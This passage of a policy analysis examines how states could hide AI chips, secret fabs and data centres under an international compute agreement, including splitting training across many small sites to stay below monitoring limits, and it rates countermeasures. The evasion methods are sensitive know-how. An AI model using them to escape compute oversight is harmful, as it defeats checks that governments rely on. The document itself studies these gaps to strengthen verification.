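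The treatment of secret fabs is the weakest part of this case. Astral Codex Ten calls control of the chip supply easy because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The 98.5% estimate covers existing chips, and the 0.1% to 1.4% range covers diversion that starts before the deal, but a secret fab would add new chips every year. The small 7nm line described earlier would make about 100,000 H100e a year. Over ten years, it could increase the covert project's stock from 500,000 H100e to 1.5 million if none of the chips failed. The project might then need less time than the authors expect.

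### Does growth shrink the hidden share?

Suppose that the world's stock doubles each year from 200 million H100e, while a violator starts with 500,000 and adds 100,000 a year from a secret fab. Its share falls quickly. The result is very different if 0.25% of all new chips leak out of declared production each year:

| Years later | World stock | Hidden stock with a small secret fab | Its share | Hidden stock if 0.25% leaks |
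|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 500,000 | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| 1 | 400 million | 600,000 | 0.15% | 1 million |
| 2 | 800 million | 700,000 | 0.09% | 2 million |
| 3 | 1.6 billion | 800,000 | 0.05% | 4 million |

Growth in declared production reduces the hidden share only if hidden production does not grow with it. That is plausible for a separate secret fab, whose size depends on its own machines, but much less so for an operator who understates yields, because every new declared fab gives that operator more processors to hide.

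The same problem affects the accuracy of the count. A 1% error in a stock of 200 million H100e is 2 million H100e, four times the size of the covert project. Most discrepancies would probably have innocent causes, but a violator could hide that much capacity without inspectors being able to tell the gap in the record from ordinary mistakes. To be sure of noticing 500,000 missing H100e, inspectors would need a count accurate to within 0.25%.

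Nobody outside the chip companies can count that precisely today. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 has a range 1.3 million H100e wide, equal to 6.5% of the world's stock at the time. Inspectors with access to fabs and data centres should be able to count much more precisely. One commenter quotes a standard from Plan A of 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute has passed verification. Even meeting that standard would leave up to 200,000 H100e unverified in a stock of 200 million.

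The forecast of 200 million is reasonable if investment continues. From about 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock would have to grow 2.15-fold a year, which is slower than its recent growth. But another commenter asked what would happen if investors lost confidence, or if shortages of power and memory delayed construction. The AI Futures Project thinks an investment slump is possible but does not expect one, and its model already includes supply bottlenecks. If the stock reached only 60 million, the same covert project would have 0.8% of it.

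Measuring a covert project by its share of world compute can also understate its strength. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, on US-China competition, argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can concentrate enough compute in one AI developer. If five leading developers split the 100 million H100e used for research equally, each would have 20 million. A covert project with 500,000 would then have 2.5% as much as each of them, which is ten times its share of the world total. The project would still be far behind, but this comparison is more relevant if the fear is that it will overtake a particular rival.

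How large the smuggled stock looks also depends on the total it is compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock, but Epoch calculates that it was roughly a third of China's.

### Lawful access and the reward for cheating

A country that can buy chips and use good AI systems lawfully has less need for secret ones. It also has more to lose if others cut it off. In a simple model, cheating adds *G* to what a country already has if nobody finds out, and costs it *L* if somebody does. Cheating pays when the chance of detection is below

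G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose that secret chips would add benefits worth 20, and that a country caught with them would lose all its lawful access. If that access is worth 10, the chance of detection must be at least 67% to deter cheating. If it is worth 100, a 17% chance is enough.

Plan A relies heavily on this effect. The two countries would raise the permitted level of AI capability together, and AI systems up to that level would be available to the whole world. A government that wanted AI for medicine or economic growth would have little reason to hide chips.

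But lawful access is a poor substitute for whatever the agreement forbids. A government that believes secret superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals might value it at 1,000 on the same scale. Even with lawful benefits of 100, cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeded 91%. In the discussion of the scenario, one participant argues that both powers would always have a reason to defect, because each could gain from AI more powerful than is best for the world as a whole. Fear of AI would only lead them to agree on a lower limit, which each would still want to break. Another replies that governments sometimes keep promises that go against their immediate interests.

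It also matters who receives the benefits. A commenter points out that Plan A could make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer while reducing the power of the leaders who have to sign it. Someone replies in the same discussion that without a deal, those leaders would lose a race in which the United States has far more compute. This is a reason for China to want a deal, but a weaker reason for its leaders to give up secret capacity after signing it.

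Recent trade in AI chips offers a limited test. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a US export rule could permit sales of up to a million AI chips to China, most of them Nvidia H200s. It calculates that these would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could make at home in a year. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this implies that China could make the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H100s a year. Epoch AI expects far more, 880,000 from Huawei alone in 2026. On Epoch's figure, the permitted sales would only slightly exceed domestic production.

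Sales on that scale would probably make smuggling less profitable, but lawful purchases did not stop it before. Smugglers brought in at least roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies bought legally. Many of the lawful chips were weakened versions, so buyers still had a reason to want better ones. The US rule also requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not reduce the supply to American customers. A cautious government might still want its own factories, since it could lose access whenever chips are scarce.

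### Building up and then leaving

All four arguments concern hidden chips, but a country could also build up its capacity openly and then withdraw from the agreement. If it lawfully held a quarter of a world stock of 200 million H100e, it would have 50 million on the day it left, a hundred times as many as the scenario's covert project. Its fabs would also keep making more. This danger led Scher and colleagues at MIRI to propose strict controls on chipmaking machines even among members of their agreement.

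The researcher Tom Davidson makes a related criticism of Plan A, comparing the extra compute to "dry tinder". Governments would stop developers from using most of it to speed up AI research, but developers could quickly switch it to that purpose if the rules collapsed.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side keeps its chips where the other can destroy them. American data centres might be in Mongolia, for example, within easy reach of China. When a commenter objected that Mongolia's power grid was far too small, the AI Futures Project replied that the new data centres would need new power stations wherever they were built.

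This threat could deter an open withdrawal if each side believes the other would carry it out, but it does much less to deter quiet cheating. Another commenter recalls that some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but their government never launched one. They expect violators to stay below the level that would provoke an attack. Destroying known data centres would also leave the hidden ones intact, making the hidden chips more valuable just after a withdrawal.

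Agreements of this kind do end. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that New START expired in 2026, three years after its suspension over tensions about Ukraine, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that governments should try to finish what they need to do within a decade or two. For chip accounting, the amount of declared capacity when an agreement ends therefore matters as well as the amount hidden during it.

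### Monitored growth or a production halt?

Some critics of Plan A would stop making advanced chips. One commenter proposes that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, their fabs, their EUV machines and the equipment for making new ones. The engineering teams would also be dispersed so that much of their practical knowledge is lost. The commenter expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, and thinks governments can control factories and machines more reliably than ideas.

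| | Monitored growth | Halt and dismantling |
|---|---|---|
| Status of a newly made AI chip | Lawful if recorded | Evidence of a violation |
| Need to know yields | High | Low |
| Machines and engineers | Mostly in declared work | Idle, destroyed or dispersed |
| Share held by 100,000 hidden H100e | 0.05% of 200 million | 10% if 1 million remain |
| If the agreement ends | A large stock is ready for use | Fabs need rebuilding |

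A halt makes some inspections much simpler, because any production would break the rule. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a fab had made 30,000 or 36,000 good processors. But this is true only if the halt covers all advanced chips. If phone processors were still lawful, a 7nm fab could stay open and inspectors would have to check its wafers as before. Another commenter accepts that the halt must be this broad and would return chip technology to roughly its 2005 level. That would affect every new computer, so it would be much harder to agree on.

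A halt also weakens the argument that scarce machines are busy with declared production. In the first example, monitored growth keeps 95 of the 100 machines making declared chips. A halt idles those 95, so inspectors have to verify that all 100 are sealed or destroyed. Destruction is easier to trust than a meter on a working machine, but until it is complete, the country has idle machines and unemployed engineers who know how to use them.

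Hidden chips also become more important after a shutdown. The AI Futures Project thinks dismantling could be as good as Plan A or better, but points out that a covert project with 100,000 AI chips would have little strategic value in a world with vast amounts of monitored compute. After a shutdown, the same project could spend a decade making its algorithms 10 to 100 times better while everyone else made no progress.

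The commenter who proposed dismantling is less worried. They estimate that espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing the project, and think governments that had just blown up their own EUV machines would probably be willing to bomb it. They also argue that under Plan A, a secret AI system might help its owner seize monitored data centres and a large robot industry, while in a dismantled economy the owner would have to build factories that other governments could see. These points are reasonable, but both the 70% figure and the willingness to bomb a nuclear-armed state are guesses.

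The two approaches also have different consequences if the agreement breaks down. One commenter argues that a shutdown which allowed fabs to grow and chip research to continue could be worse than no shutdown, because AI development would restart with far more compute. The commenter would shrink the industry and ban research on more efficient chips. They also expect the number of hidden chips to fall during a long halt, as chips wear out, owners sell them to buy-back programmes and more people have a chance to inform on the owners.

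The AI Futures Project considers it important to know how long rebuilding would take and would like to see a proper analysis. China's programme to build an EUV machine is the closest comparison. By one commenter's account it began around 2019, and China aims to make working chips with the machine by 2028, about nine years later. The programme had help from former ASML engineers and parts of an existing supply chain, so it supports the lower end of the 10-to-20-year range. A state with hidden DUV machines could return to 7nm production much sooner.

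Secret fabs are therefore a greater danger under a halt than under monitored growth, where dishonest declared fabs could hide more chips. The commenter who favours dismantling suggests that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a covert project would need about 20,000 new H100e a year to keep 100,000 running. After a halt, it could get them only from old stocks or a secret fab. The small 7nm line would make about that many even at a yield of 9%.

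## How much hidden computing power would defeat an agreement?

The amount depends mainly on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit the total compute used in a training run: the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The loosest of these limits is a thousand times the strictest.

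| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors training above (FLOP) | Limits on processing speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 100, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 1,000, ban above 100,000 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, so their entry is tentative. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. Some existing models already exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator could therefore break the strictest rule by training a model comparable to one the public can already download.

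### From hidden chips to training time

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that, then

training time = compute limit ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
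| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 2 months |

Training in 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. Failed runs and experiments would lengthen the whole project.

Eight years is too long for a training run to be worthwhile, since someone who started later with better chips and algorithms would finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies a formula for the longest sensible run, which is one divided by the combined growth rates of hardware, software and spending. Under an agreement that slowed all three, he assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. Converted to continuous rates, these give

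1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) ≈ 2 years

In two years, about 40 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 400 could reach 10²⁵ and 40,000 could reach 10²⁷. These are rough minimum sizes for a hidden stock that could break each limit. At today's growth rates, the longest sensible run is only about four and a half months, and reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would take about 210,000 H100s.

No inventory could rule out 40 hidden chips in a world with tens of millions. Under the strictest rule, chip accounting therefore cannot guarantee that nobody exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, but it can limit the size of a secret model. If inspectors showed that at most 10,000 H100s were hidden, they would know that a secret run was unlikely to exceed about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years.

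A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves more room for error. It is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman quotes. But the small secret 7nm line described earlier could make 40,000 H100e in about five months at a 50% yield, and the covert project in *AI 2040* would have more than ten times that many.

### Two meanings of "too much"

If an agreement limits capability, the absolute size of the hidden stock is what matters, as it is with old unregistered chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments might track most of the world's compute and still miss enough for a large training run.

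In a race, the importance of hidden compute depends on its size relative to the leading developers' compute. If governments would tolerate a secret rival with 1% of a leader's compute, they could tolerate 20,000 hidden H100e when the leader had 2 million, and 200,000 when it had 20 million. With 200,000, a hidden project could break the 10²⁷ limit several times over and still be far behind in the race.

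If a halt limits every lawful developer to training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret project that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP uses ten times as much compute as any new lawful training run, even though its chips are a tiny share of the world's total.

A violator also needs to succeed only once. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. If a dangerous model leaked, a violator would need only a handful of hidden chips to run it, rather than the thousands needed to train one.

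### Could the chips run unseen?

A secret producer has to put its chips somewhere, so inspectors who missed the fab might still find the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how this becomes harder as the site shrinks:

| Chips at the site (H100e) | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
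| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

The largest of these sites needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling equipment would stand out on a building that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 H100e would not stand out even by its power use, because millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount.

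Clymer's satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore does not show whether the classifier can find sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100e rests on this single open study. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, and smaller ones may be detectable with more effort. But if owners actively conceal their sites, they say, even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out. An owner could generate power on site to stay out of the utility's records, or build underground. Seismic sensors can pick up underground machinery, but they have to be placed nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

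Researchers who rely on public sources miss much larger sites than Clymer's classifier does. Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant AI compute. Clymer's classifier reliably found sites as small as 10 megawatts.

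Secretly made chips would probably be somewhat easier to find than smuggled ones because they would be less energy-efficient. An A100, the stand-in for a 7nm chip in earlier sections, is rated at 400 watts, and an H100 at 700. It takes more than three A100s to match an H100, so the same computing power needs about 1.8 times as much electricity. A hidden stock of 40,000 H100e would draw roughly 70 megawatts instead of 40, which would be hard to conceal in one building.

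### Training across many small sites

The owner could avoid this by dividing the chips among 40 or more sites and using distributed training. Newer methods keep communication between the sites low. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of the changes to their copies, combine them and continue training.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much computation a developer could do by linking sites that each stayed below Scher and colleagues' monitoring limit of 16 H100e. He concludes that a developer could pass 10²⁴ FLOP with less than $2 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. Scher and colleagues' draft already forbids linking sites in this way, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But an inspector who found a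 single small site might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger cluster.

The finding is strongest for the lowest limits. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the strictest limit, and Rahman extrapolates from even smaller experiments. He is confident that distributed training can cross the existing and proposed limits, but much less sure of the costs above 10²⁶ FLOP. His published results stop there, at a tenth of the limit that Miotti and Aguirre propose. Distributed training would also produce worse models for the same compute. In his simulation, the model from the 10²⁶ FLOP run is only as good as one from an efficient single-site run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

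A state could reduce these losses by using fewer, larger sites. Rahman finds that costs rise much less steeply when each site can hold more chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even a site with 1,000 H100e is hard to distinguish from other buildings.

He rates six possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
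| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four, but rates none of them highly against a state. The registry would also miss secretly made chips, because the alarm depends on a recorded chip ceasing to report its location, and these chips would never have reported one. Rahman acknowledges that large-scale smuggling or fabrication could get around the registry. The registry's rating should therefore be lower than "medium" against a state with a secret fab.

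MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, adds a memory limit to the institute's draft agreement. Unregistered clusters could have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a large model while staying below a limit on speed alone. According to the summary, the change would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper gives the same fivefold figure but estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost only about 50% more.

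More sites mean more technicians, deliveries and rented buildings, and so more chances that someone talks or that inspectors find a site that leads them to the rest. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret, because it expects tens of thousands of sites. That is convincing for a very large training run, but Rahman finds that a few dozen sites are enough for 10²⁵ FLOP, or fewer than 200 with the memory limit. A government could probably staff that many with people it trusted. With some newer methods, training continues when sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

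*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. He may be close to right if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. But to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would still need tens of thousands of AI chips, which are much easier to control than ordinary computers.

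### How better algorithms reduce the margin

These figures assume today's algorithms. As noted earlier, better algorithms make the same hidden stock more useful each year.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a 95% range of 1.8 to 6.3. Barnett gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year, drawn from several studies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute, and found yearly reductions of 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. It had little data, however, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

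The table starts with the 40,000 H100e that could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, and shows how many would be enough for an equally capable model later:

| Yearly reduction in compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 16 H100e are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 27,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 19 |
| 3 times | 13,000 | 4,400 | 1,500 | 7 |
| 10 times | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 3.4 |
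| 60 times | 670 | 11 | Less than 1 | 1.9 |

The first row uses the slower rate of progress that Rahman assumes under an agreement. At the threefold rate common in this field, the necessary stock takes about 15 months to fall below 10,000 H100e, roughly the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

A hidden project might benefit less from new algorithms than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations, the move to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more in larger training runs. If future advances are similar, a project with a few hundred chips would gain much less from them than a leading developer. This is less reassuring for a project with 40,000 chips, which could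 do very large runs itself.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or more efficient, and research that undermines verification. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls about 59,000-fold in ten years. If a ban made this progress ten times slower, the compute needed would fall only threefold over the same period.

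Assuming a slowdown that large may be optimistic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Progress might also fall by less than effort, because some of the most capable researchers could continue the work for a government.

The ban on research is hard to enforce because many experiments are small. The same paper cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many methods that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers also need to test their ideas in larger runs, which inspectors have a better chance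 of finding. Scher and colleagues would require approval for lawful runs above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would check that these runs used only permitted techniques. A project with its own hidden chips could run the larger tests in secret, so the ban also depends on keeping the hidden stock small.

Inspectors could monitor people as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills and lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, whistleblower rewards, code reviews and sting operations. Many of these measures are intrusive, some are not ready for use, and the paper does not settle which research to ban. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres would probably be just as unwilling to open a classified research programme.

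AI systems that can do the research themselves would make these restrictions much harder to enforce, because they are easy to copy and the smaller ones may run on consumer hardware. Monitoring them would, however, raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Barnett warns that such systems could speed up algorithmic progress just by running, with no large training run needed. A hidden stock of chips too small to train a forbidden model could then run AI researchers, whose discoveries might reduce the compute needed for training until the same chips were enough.
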